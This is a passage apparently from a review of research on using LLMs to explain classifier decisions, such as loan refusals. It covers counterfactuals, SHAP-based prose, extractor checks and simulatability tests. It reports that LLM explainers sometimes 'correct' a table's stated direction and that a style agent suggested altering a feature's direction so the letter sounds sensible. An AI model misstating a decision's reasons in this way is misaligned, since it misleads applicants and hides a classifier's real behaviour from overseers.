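Each answer needs a different check. The scores confirm the sentence about evidence. The sentence about the employer's letter may be true of the file and still be false as a reason for the decision, since the invented classifier never receives such letters. The sentence about the edit is a prediction, and running the classifier on the edited application would test it.

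SHAP values can't replace that run, because they are averages. The missed payment has a SHAP value of 1.0 for "decline", but it adds 1.5 to the score once the loan length is known.

Researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). A counterfactual shows how a small change to the input could alter the outcome, while a contrastive explanation explains how two outcomes differ. Such a change can help answer a contrastive question, but a list of changes may not show why the original input got its label.

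In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define an answer to "why P and not Q?" that has one part that holds only for the actual case, another that holds only for the contrasting case, and a context that both cases share. Together with the context, the first part must guarantee P and exclude Q, and the second must guarantee Q and exclude P. Among the shortest answers, they prefer the one with the most in the shared context.

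One of their examples can be adapted to loans. Suppose a lender declines people with exactly two of three risk factors: a long loan, a missed payment and other debts. It refers people with exactly one. The first applicant has a long loan and a missed payment, and the second has only a long loan. The explanation for the different decisions is that both have long loans and no other debts, but only the first has missed a payment. The explanation must include what the applicants share, because a missed payment alone would have led to a referral. Computing such an explanation requires the classifier's rule as a logical formula, which nobody has for most modern classifiers.

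### Prompting for a contrast

Language models can write contrasts without access to scores. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had models compare two possible answers before choosing one. In one question, somebody buys peanuts and raisins and wants the sweeter snack, and the model has to work out which one they eat.

People often explain a choice between two options by contrasting them. The researchers asked ten annotators to answer 100 questions from two datasets, Winogrande and PIQA, and to explain their answers in any way they liked. The explanations explicitly contrasted the options for 76% of the Winogrande questions and 64% of the PIQA questions.

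The researchers collected common sentence patterns, such as "P are _ while Q are _", from other human explanations. They put the two options into a pattern and gave it to the explainer with a version of the question that did not reveal the answer. The explainer filled the remaining gaps, producing sentences like "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet". A second language model, GPT2-XL, then chose the option that made the question and explanation together more probable. Without training on the task, GPT2-XL got 54.8% of the Winogrande questions right with no explanation and 60.3% with explanations from T5-11B, the largest explainer. On PIQA, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 73.4%.

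To test whether GPT2-XL relied on the contrast, the researchers swapped the two options in each explanation. The example would become "Raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet", which should favour peanuts. Human judges were told to assume the swapped explanation was true, and they found the other option more likely than before in 66.9% of Winogrande cases and 59.4% of PIQA cases. GPT2-XL's accuracy with T5-11B's explanations fell only from 60.3% to 57.6% on Winogrande and from 73.4% to 69.5% on PIQA.

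Paranjape and colleagues conclude that the model uses some of the contrast. That seems right, but swapped explanations from T5-11B still gave better results on both datasets than no explanation. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on matching each property to the right option. Mentioning a relevant property such as sweetness may have been enough to help.

Another test replaced the options shown to GPT2-XL with placeholders, so it could learn only from the explanation that, say, the first option was salty and the second sweet. After training on Winogrande, GPT2-XL got 70.4% of questions right when the explainer had seen the real options, and 63.2% when it had not. So the explanations contained useful information, even if GPT2-XL did not always use it when it could see the options itself.

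Crowdworkers judged only 43.0% of the Winogrande explanations factual, even though the sample came from questions where an explanation had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They rated 42.8% of the explanations helpful, compared with 22.5% for an earlier method that used general questions such as "What are the properties of gold?"

The number of contrasts grows quickly with the number of options. For CommonsenseQA, where each question has five answers, Paranjape and colleagues had the models compare all ten pairs and choose the answer that won most often. Accuracy was 38.1%, barely above the 37.2% that GPT2-XL achieved without explanations.

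### Supplying the missing fact

If an LLM rejects an option because some fact is missing, we can add the fact and ask again. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tried this with six open LLMs. The models answered questions by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile from the 2WikiMultihopQA dataset.

For one question, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out another candidate, *The Hole in the Wall*, because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving 2010 as the year of death. The sentence was false because it came from another film's profile with the name changed, but the LLM's only stated objection had been that the information was missing. When Rastogi asked the question again in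 a new conversation, the LLM chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

Any added sentence might have disturbed the choice, so Rastogi asked each question in five versions:

- with no change
- with the missing fact added to the rejected rival's profile
- with an irrelevant sentence of similar length added to the rival's profile
- with the missing fact added to the profile of an option that the LLM had not mentioned
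- with the irrelevant sentence added to that unmentioned option's profile

The unchanged version always gave the original answer again, so random variation can't explain the switches.

The clearest support for the stated reasons came from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions with four options. Only the missing fact moved the choice to the rival in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7. Dividing 25 by 7 gives an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The result stayed significant after correction for twelve tests and did not depend on any single LLM. But in more than nine out of ten of the roughly 380 cases, the two sentences had the same effect on whether the LLM chose the rival.

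Rastogi repeated the experiment with three other LLMs, and then with the original three and six options. The table gives the odds ratios. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant after the correction.

| Comparison | Original LLMs, four options | Other LLMs, four options | Original LLMs, six options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rival | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
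| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
| Missing fact, at the rival against the unmentioned option | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rival against the unmentioned option | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

The effect at the rival did not replicate in the other LLMs, where the counts were 10 and 6, but these samples may have been too small to detect an effect like the original one. Rastogi had designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned option. If a criterion really guides the choice, supplying the fact should help any option that lacks it. The odds ratios are in that direction in all three runs, but only the run with six options gave a significant result, and that result is no longer significant if we leave out Mistral.

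The strongest result comes from the irrelevant sentence, not the missing fact. With six options, the irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the rival but not to the unmentioned option in 36 cases, and did the opposite in 9. The rival an LLM names is usually its second choice. Before any editing, the rival's average probability was more than twice the unmentioned option's, so a smaller change may be enough to switch the choice to it. Rastogi could test this explanation properly in only one LLM, and the results were inconclusive.

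The missing fact and the irrelevant sentence also differed in fluency. In the third of cases where their fluency was most similar, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An early version of Rastogi's program misread 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, recording the option the LLM had just rejected as its choice. Without a correction, six results would have looked significant instead of four.

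Even without an inserted sentence, about 32% of the specific complaints were false. The profile already contained the fact that the LLM called missing, so anyone with the profile could have caught the error. The LLMs seldom made specific complaints unless asked. In a pilot, asking raised the share of answers that contained one from 20.8% to 72.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 68%.

The results may not apply to classifiers in general. Each option in a question has a profile that a researcher can edit separately, but a label such as "refer to a person" has no profile. For the loan classifier, the equivalent test would add an employer's letter to the applicant's file. The six LLMs were also small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and four of them were Qwen models or built on one.

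### Writing the edit that would change the label

LLMs can also write a counterfactual for their own label. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this with seven LLMs. Each LLM answered a question, then rewrote the question so that its own answer would change to a given target. The researchers then gave the LLM the rewritten question in a new conversation.

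In one case, Llama-3.1-70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets and brownies weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it for a version of the problem with the answer 25, and it changed 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the LLM answered 26.

On such arithmetic problems, the rewritten version produced the target answer between 0% and 13% of the time, depending on the LLM. The LLMs did much better on film reviews, where six of the seven reached the target label 84% to 99% of the time and the seventh reached it 42% of the time. When the LLMs had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

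Keeping the earlier conversation in the prompt raised Mistral-Small-24B's success on arithmetic from 0% to 86%, perhaps because the LLM could copy the target from the earlier request. A check in the same conversation can therefore pass an edit that would fail without that conversation in the prompt.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, although their three LLMs had at most 8 billion parameters. They asked each LLM to rewrite a film review with as few new words as possible so that the LLM would change its label. In a review complaining that a film only hinted at being fun, Llama 3-8B changed "Alas, these are only hints" to "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Such edits changed the label 94% of the time for Llama 3-8B, 95% for Gemma-7B and 39% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

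The same LLMs did much worse on food recall notices, which they had to sort into six kinds of hazard. Only 11% to 41% of their edits changed the label. The LLMs often found the important word but failed to replace it with evidence for another label. The Gemma models put bold markers around "salmonella", and Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. The request had not named a new label, and Randl and colleagues think that naming one could help.

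The results of these studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that most of the LLMs could reverse the sentiment of a film review. That task is easier than the others because there is only one other label and many everyday words suggest it, whereas arithmetic requires one exact number. The food notices had five other possible labels, and the LLMs already classified them poorly, so they were unlikely to predict correctly how they would label an edited notice.

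The two groups also drew conclusions about different uses. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that we often can't put much trust in an edit as the LLM writes it. Randl and colleagues recommend counterfactuals if someone adapts the prompt to the task and checks each edit by running it through the LLM again. Even if only 41% of edits work, a user who checks them all can keep the ones that do.

Even an edit that works can be uninformative. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven LLMs, including OpenAI's o3, on predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each case had between two and four features. With so few, the researchers could get the LLM's label for every combination of values in the dataset and find the smallest change that would alter it. They then measured how far the LLM's own edit overshot:

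excess distance = distance to the LLM's edit − distance to the nearest edit that works

On this scale, 1 is the distance between the dataset's extremes. When the prompt did not ask for a small edit, o3's edits changed the label every time, but they went further than needed by an average of 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This answer is correct, but it reveals almost nothing about the smallest change that would move o3's prediction above $1.5 million.

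When the researchers also asked for the smallest edit that would change the label, the LLMs tended to change too little. On the income data, the average share of edits that changed the label fell from 97% to 36%. No LLM found the smallest working edit in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the income task with Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all of them, so unstable labels can't explain most of the failures.

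Both errors could harm a loan applicant. Suppose the classifier refuses a 48-month loan but would approve one of 30 months. "We would have approved a six-month loan" is true, but it may persuade the applicant to give up. An applicant who is falsely told "We would have approved a 42-month loan" and applies for one will be refused again. Running the classifier once on a 42-month loan would reveal the false statement, but someone would have to try lengths between six and 48 months to find out that six is far shorter than necessary.

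Once somebody does that, the LLM is only suggesting edits, and another program could suggest them instead. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) describes a program that searches for edits that explain LLMs' responses. It removes parts of a prompt, has a language model fill the gaps and gives each new version to the LLM under study. It continues from the most promising versions until the response changes enough or the program reaches a limit on the number of runs. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B reversed its answer when the prompt asked about conservatism instead of right-wing conservatism. The search found far more such changes than asking an LLM to write the edits did.

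A lender could run a similar search on its own loan classifier, but an applicant who has only the letter would have to apply again to find out whether the suggested change works.

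## Giving the explainer evidence from the classifier

A lender can run its own classifier as often as it likes, so it can collect evidence about a decision before an LLM explains the decision to the applicant. The LLM then only has to put the supplied reasons into prose instead of guessing them.

### Guessing a ranking and copying one

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two jobs in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They used records of 39,239 loans that the online lender LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011, with 24 features for each loan, such as income, credit score and home state. They trained two classifiers to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. The first, a logistic regression, gives each feature a fixed weight. The second, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, so the effect of one feature can depend on the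 others.

For 500 loans, the researchers ranked the features by their contribution to the prediction. They used SHAP values for XGBoost and, for the logistic regression, each feature's weight multiplied by the borrower's value for that feature. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the same ranking.

When the prompt contained the ranking, the LLMs reproduced it almost perfectly. The only error in 3,000 answers was that Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". But the test was easy because the prompt told the LLMs to copy a list of names in order and write nothing else, so they had no chance to get a feature's direction wrong or invent a cause.

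In the other test, the prompt contained only the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default. The LLMs had to name the four features that contributed most. The table shows what share of the four they got right, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with two.

| Classifier | LLM | No examples | Two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% |
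| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% |
| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| XGBoost | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 16.7% right on average. Without examples, no LLM did much better, and Claude and Gemini did far worse on the logistic regression. Their knowledge of lending seems to have led them away from the features this classifier relied on. For example, the interest rate and the debt-to-income ratio, which a credit analyst might expect to matter a lot, came 17th and 11th in the one logistic regression ranking that the paper prints in full.

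The two worked examples were the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data, each with the correct top four features. For the logistic regression, the lowest-risk borrower had a recorded income of $6 million and asked to borrow $5,000. The examples helped most with the logistic regression. Its weights are the same for every borrower, so an LLM can improve its score just by repeating features from the examples. XGBoost's top features vary more between borrowers, so two examples give little information about a third.

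Geng and colleagues also asked the LLMs to rank all 24 features. Gemini often stopped after one or two. For the other two LLMs, they measured agreement in order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists put their shared features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Among the top ten features, the examples raised Claude's tau from −0.24 to 0.12 for the logistic regression but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.18 for XGBoost.

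Geng and colleagues asked for four features because explanations of credit decisions usually give only a few main reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act set requirements for the notices that lenders send after adverse decisions, including the reasons they give. A letter based on guesses could therefore mislead the applicant and cause legal trouble. Geng and colleagues caution that agreement with SHAP values doesn't make a letter legally sufficient. In the European Union, the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act can cover loan refusals, because the Act counts most credit scoring as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, gives December 2, 2027 as the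 new date for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, so it is less clear whether the postponement covers it.

### Showing the explainer what the classifier does

An LLM might also infer the reasons for a classifier's decision from how the classifier responds to different inputs. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) tried this in *In-Context Explainers*, mainly with GPT-4. They made small random changes to a case, ran the classifier on each altered version and put 16 of the results in the prompt. They then asked GPT-4 to rank the features by importance.

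One prompt concerned a classifier that predicts whether blood donors will return. GPT-4 found that the output tended to be 0 when feature A rose and 1 when it fell, that C had the opposite pattern, and that B and D had no clear pattern. It correctly answered "A, C, B, D".

The researchers concluded that LLMs can explain other classifiers about as well as standard methods. Some of their figures support this. In data on whether defendants would commit violent crimes if released on bail, GPT-4 scored 0.76 (where 1 is perfect) for agreement with the largest weights in a logistic regression. Random choice scored 0.31 and SHAP 0.47. On credit card data, GPT-4 scored 0.65 and SHAP 0.21.

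It may seem odd that SHAP does so badly at explaining such a simple classifier. The reason is that a weight and a SHAP value measure different things. If the features vary independently, the SHAP value in a logistic regression's underlying score is:

φᵢ = weight of feature i × (this applicant's value − average value)

Suppose loan length has a weight of 3 and income a weight of 1, both on a common scale. An applicant's loan length is 0.1 above average and their income is 2 above average, so loan length contributes 0.3 and income contributes 2. SHAP would rank income first, and the researchers' test would mark that as an error because loan length has the larger weight. GPT-4 had seen how the output responded to small changes, which is much closer to what the weights measure. The tests on neural networks also used small random changes, so they favoured the same kind of answer. These results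 are good evidence that GPT-4 can find the features to which a classifier is most sensitive, but not that it explains individual decisions better than SHAP.

A fairer comparison is with LIME, a standard method that also alters a case many times and fits a simple linear formula to the classifier's outputs. With the same 16 altered cases, LIME did about as well as GPT-4 on the tabular datasets. LIME recovered the weights almost perfectly when it used its usual larger sample. GPT-4 got worse when Kroeger and colleagues gave it many more cases, perhaps because it handled the longer prompt poorly.

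In another version, the prompt contained four cases with feature rankings from a standard method, and GPT-4 had to rank the features for a new case. It matched some methods closely. But several of those methods give a logistic regression the same ranking for every case, so GPT-4 could match them by copying the ranking from any example. This may be why four examples seemed to be enough here, while two examples helped little with XGBoost in the study by Geng and colleagues.

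The prompts called the features in these tables A, B, C and so on, and did not mention blood donors or defendants. GPT-4 therefore could not use general knowledge about bail or credit, so whatever it got right had to come from the classifier's outputs. When several features in the bail data were about equally important, GPT-4 tended to list them in alphabetical order. With the simpler of two prompts, it picked the correct top feature only 1% of the time.

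An LLM that knew the features' names would probably fall back on something less obvious than the alphabet. Geng and colleagues gave their LLMs the names but no classifier outputs beyond the two examples, and the LLMs did badly. The studies differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that general knowledge is a poor substitute for evidence from the classifier. Neither study shows what happens when an LLM has both and they conflict.

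Kroeger and colleagues also tested classifiers of reviews, where the features were real words. GPT-4 received versions of a review with some words missing, along with the classifier's outputs, and picked the three most important words. On Amazon reviews, it scored 0.41 on a measure of how far removing the chosen words moved the prediction, compared with 0.30 for random words and 0.43 for LIME. An LLM could find some of the important words without the outputs, by looking for words like "great". The researchers didn't test GPT-4 without the outputs, so the results don't show how much the outputs helped. For "It looked like a wonderful story", GPT-4 chose "it", "looked" and "like" rather than "wonderful", so in at least that case it wasn't just picking the most obvious word.

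### From SHAP values to prose

Most systems that write such explanations leave the analysis to another program. *How good is my story?* sets out a typical procedure for a classifier with two labels:

1. The classifier gives the applicant a label and a probability.
2. A program calculates a SHAP value for every feature.
3. It sorts the features by the size of their SHAP values, whether positive or negative, and keeps the top four.
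4. It puts these in a table with the applicant's value for each feature, the average value and a short description.
5. It adds the table to a prompt that describes the data, explains what SHAP values are and gives rules for the text.
6. The LLM writes the explanation.

Under the rules, the LLM writes about ten sentences, with no lists or tables. It must state how important each feature was and the direction of its effect, and briefly suggest why. One dataset covers football teams, and the classifier predicts whether one of a team's players will be man of the match. In the paper's example, the LLM reports that a team's two goals raised its chances and that its eight attempts on goal, below the average of about 12, lowered them.

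These rules make a large difference. *How good is my story?* compares them with a short prompt that contained the same data but less detailed instructions. Across the four LLMs, 82% to 93% of features had the correct rank with the full rules, compared with 64% to 80% with the short prompt. The share with the correct direction was at least 96% with the full rules and 77% to 92% with the short prompt. The LLMs quoted the features' values about equally well with either prompt. So LLMs can copy a ranking almost perfectly, but they often change it when they turn it into a story.

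Developers use the same division of labour for text classifiers. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, describe a program that scores the words in a text by eight methods and has Llama 3.3 70B describe the scores. They deliberately don't ask Llama to work out for itself why the classifier chose the label. In one of their examples, a classifier mislabelled the review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". Without the scores, an LLM might guess that the word "masterpiece" caused the error.

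Some systems give the LLM additional material. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its explainer receives the SHAP values, the patient's clinical notes and a collection of medical knowledge. The extra material could help a doctor understand the patient's condition, but the classifier doesn't read the notes, so their contents may have had no part in the prediction.

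### Checking the prose against the table

Comparing thousands of explanations with SHAP tables by hand would be tedious, so *How good is my story?* uses a second LLM, the extractor, to list the value, direction of influence and rank that each explanation gives for each feature. An ordinary program then compares the list with the table. Value accuracy, sign accuracy and rank accuracy are the shares of values, directions and ranks that match the table.

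Take the invented loan classifier again, and its reasons for choosing "decline" rather than "approve". Loan length contributed +3.0, the missed payment +1.5 and income −1.0. Suppose the loan was for 48 months and an LLM wrote:

"We declined your application mainly because you missed one payment. The 36-month term also counted against you, and so did your income."

The comparison would look like this:

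| Feature | Value in letter | True value | Direction in letter | True direction | Rank in letter | True rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | + | + | 1 | 2 |
| Loan length | 36 | 48 | + | + | 2 | 1 |
| Income | not stated | $3,000 a month | + | − | 3 | 3 |

Sign accuracy is two out of three. Rank accuracy is one out of three, because swapping two features puts both in the wrong place. Value accuracy depends on how we treat income, whose value the letter doesn't mention. *How good is my story?* leaves out unstated values, which gives one out of two. A later study by two researchers at the same university counts them as correct, which gives two out of three and means that a vague letter can score well on values.

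The extractor can make mistakes too. To test it, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values in 60 tables and had GPT-4o write explanations from them. Every explanation should therefore have contained errors when checked against the original table, and the extractor, also GPT-4o, found at least one in each. It also flagged 8 of 60 explanations written by members of the research team. Seven of these contained real mistakes or were ambiguous, and one was a false alarm. False alarms therefore seem rare, but the shuffling test doesn't show how often the extractor would miss a single wrong direction in an otherwise correct letter, because shuffling a table usually creates several errors and the extractor needed to catch only one.

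The same checks show that people also make mistakes at this task. Their explanations had a rank accuracy of about 94% to 97%, a sign accuracy of 97% and a value accuracy of 93% to 95%. GPT-4o did about as well.

Newer LLMs still make errors, according to Van den Bulck and colleagues. All the LLMs they tested stated at least 90% of values correctly on every dataset, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best sign and rank accuracy. In 86% of sign errors, the LLM presented something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. For instance, a "critical" credit history sounds bad but counted in the applicant's favour in the German loan data. Most rank errors (82%) only reordered the correct top three features, but GPT-4o-mini put the checking account first whatever its SHAP value.

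*How good is my story?* used falsified tables to measure how often an LLM's expectations override the table. The researchers reversed the order of the top four features and the sign of each SHAP value, so a table might show that scoring goals had hurt a team's chances. The LLMs nearly always followed the false order. But for between 15% and 31% of the features, depending on the LLM, they gave the true direction instead of the false one in the prompt. With genuine tables, they contradicted the stated direction only about 1% to 4% of the time.

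A false order, such as ranking attempts above goals, is easier to accept than a false direction, which can sound absurd. In data about students, the LLMs most often "corrected" the claim that having failed classes made a student more likely to pass. They happened to be right, because the researchers had falsified the table. But if a classifier really had learned something that strange, correcting it would hide it from the people most interested in finding it.

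The researchers also tried to judge the causes that LLMs add to the facts in the table, such as the idea that aggressive play puts off the people who choose the man of the match. They used perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy", for example, had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they made 47 claims from the explanations less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it didn't rise consistently for claims from the explanations with falsified tables, because an LLM that has to defend an odd statement can usually find a reason that sounds normal.

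### Sending the errors back

If a program can detect an error in an explanation, it can send the error back to the LLM for correction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that does this with agents, which are LLMs with separate roles. One agent extracts the claims from an explanation, as above. A program compares them with the SHAP table and reports any errors, such as the wrong direction for a feature. A second agent then rewrites the explanation. The cycle repeats until the program finds no errors or the system reaches the maximum number of rounds.

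The researchers deliberately started with the worst of four batches of explanations. It contained 100 explanations by an older DeepSeek model, 20 from each of five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in both roles, found errors in 30 of the explanations. After one rewrite, 6 still had errors, and after two, 3 did. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100% and value accuracy from 99.0% to 99.8%.

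The researchers also tried adding a critic that gives the correct rank, direction or value instead of just reporting an error, and an agent that suggests ways to make the text read better. The table shows how many of the 100 explanations still had errors after two rewrites.

| LLM | Error reports only | With critic | With critic and style advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
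| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama needed the critic's feedback, while Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the right answer in the SHAP table still in their prompts. The feedback sometimes hindered corrections. One explanation correctly placed the least important of four features last, but introduced it with "most critically". The critic's instructions were to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. Because the order was already right, the writer left the text unchanged, including the misleading words.

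The style agent's advice undid much of the improvement. The agent did not check its suggestions against the SHAP table. It often recommended grouping the favourable factors, which reads better but disturbs the ranking, and it sometimes suggested changing the stated direction of a feature's effect to make the explanation more sensible. A lender that edits its letters for readability might introduce the same errors, so it would need to repeat the check after the last edit.

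Many of the remaining errors arose in extraction, not in the explanations themselves. Some texts described one feature as having a "slight" effect and another as having a "minor" one, and the extractor could not tell which mattered more. Claude did well partly because it rewrote such passages with phrases like "the second most impactful factor". He and Martens also had five LLMs read each text and vote on its meaning. Voting left Claude with a single unfaithful explanation in the version without a critic. But it made DeepSeek's results worse in some versions, because DeepSeek was better at reading these texts than the LLMs that could outvote it. All five LLMs had misread four of 18 texts that the vote still got wrong.

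Most of the LLMs improved little further when allowed up to nine rewrites. Longer explanations were harder to get right. With eight features instead of four, the version using Claude and a simple rule-based critic started at a rank accuracy of 75% and reached 94% after two rewrites, compared with 96% for four features.

The figures may overstate how well the system works. The same extractor finds the errors and checks whether any remain in the rewritten text, so any error it misses is not counted. He and Martens read the explanations that failed the final check, but they did not look for errors in those that passed because there were too many. They relied instead on the earlier test with shuffled tables, in which the extractor missed no errors.

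### When the table is misleading

All these checks assume the SHAP table is correct, but it can be misleading too. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares SHAP's ranking of features with a ranking by how sensitive the model's output is to each one. The correlation between the two is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are random. It averaged 0.63 for models that predict Californian house prices, but only 0.29 for models that predict wine quality from eleven related chemical measurements. SHAP values aren't meant to measure sensitivity alone, so we shouldn't expect perfect agreement. Still, the much lower figure for wine suggests that SHAP is worse at separating the effects of features that vary together. Lenders' data contains many such features. In the LendingClub records, for example, the loan amount and interest rate largely determine the monthly payment.

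Other methods of scoring features would give the explainer different evidence. In the film review test by Dhaini and colleagues, SHAP's scores agreed best with the words people had marked as important. A simpler method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, did best on two of the four faithfulness tests and worst on another. An LLM could describe either set of scores accurately, and the extractor would pass both explanations, even though they might cite different words for the same label.

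## Testing whether an explanation matches the classifier

A lender can check an explanation without a SHAP table by testing whether it helps people predict what the classifier will do. Suppose a refused applicant reads, "We declined your application because the loan was too long." The applicant would expect a 24-month loan to improve the result and a small pay rise to make no difference. The lender can run both altered applications through the classifier to test those expectations. The false letter about income would have led the applicant to expect the pay rise to help and the shorter loan to make no difference.

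*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict the classifier's labels for related inputs. Researchers call this property simulatability. The test only requires running the classifier on more inputs, so it can work whether the classifier or another model wrote the explanation.

### Measuring the gain

Observers often predict correctly without any explanation, because many small changes leave the label as it was. The test therefore has the observer make each prediction twice. Both times, the observer sees the original input, its label and the related input. The second time, the observer also sees the explanation. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain:

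NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 79 right with them. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. The largest possible gain was 0.30, because the observer made 30 mistakes without explanations, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The nine extra correct predictions are a net figure, so the explanations may, for example, have corrected 12 mistakes and caused three new ones.

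An NSG of 1 means the observer predicted every label correctly with the explanations, and 0 means the explanations did not change overall accuracy. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, the NSG is −0.20. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives an NSG of 0.30 but takes only three more correct predictions in 100, so chance can change the score a lot when observers already do well without explanations.

### Predicting the answers of 18 LLMs

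The researchers tested self-explanations by 18 LLMs from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each LLM acted as a classifier with two labels, predicting, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave, and explained its answer. Six of the seven datasets were tables of data about patients, employees, bank customers and people in a census. The researchers turned these tables into short descriptions. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

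The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of the seven datasets. In the six tabular datasets, each pair was two real rows that differed in at most two features. Using real rows avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried a method by Matton and colleagues that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

Five LLMs served as observers. The table gives their average results for six of the 18 LLMs. The last column shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

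| LLM | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All observers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

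Explanations helped for all 18 LLMs, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families showed no such trend. Longer reasoning before the answer made little difference.

These figures measure agreement with the LLM's own answers, which were often wrong. GPT-5.2 classified only 57% of the heart disease cases correctly. An explanation can be faithful to a mistaken decision, and someone who wants to contest that decision needs a faithful explanation.

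The LLMs sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so even a perfect explanation could not have achieved an NSG of 100%. The researchers estimated the highest possible score by having two LLMs answer every question many times. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the NSG their explanations achieved.

The NSG also varied widely by subject. Across all 18 LLMs, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers less accurate, with an NSG of −30.4%.

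The observers tended to predict too many changes. When the answer had stayed the same, one of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them. The researchers think the explanations corrected the observers' errors. But a persuasive explanation for the original label may make observers less likely to expect a change even if its reasons are false, so some of the gain could come from persuasiveness alone.

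### Explanations that misled every observer

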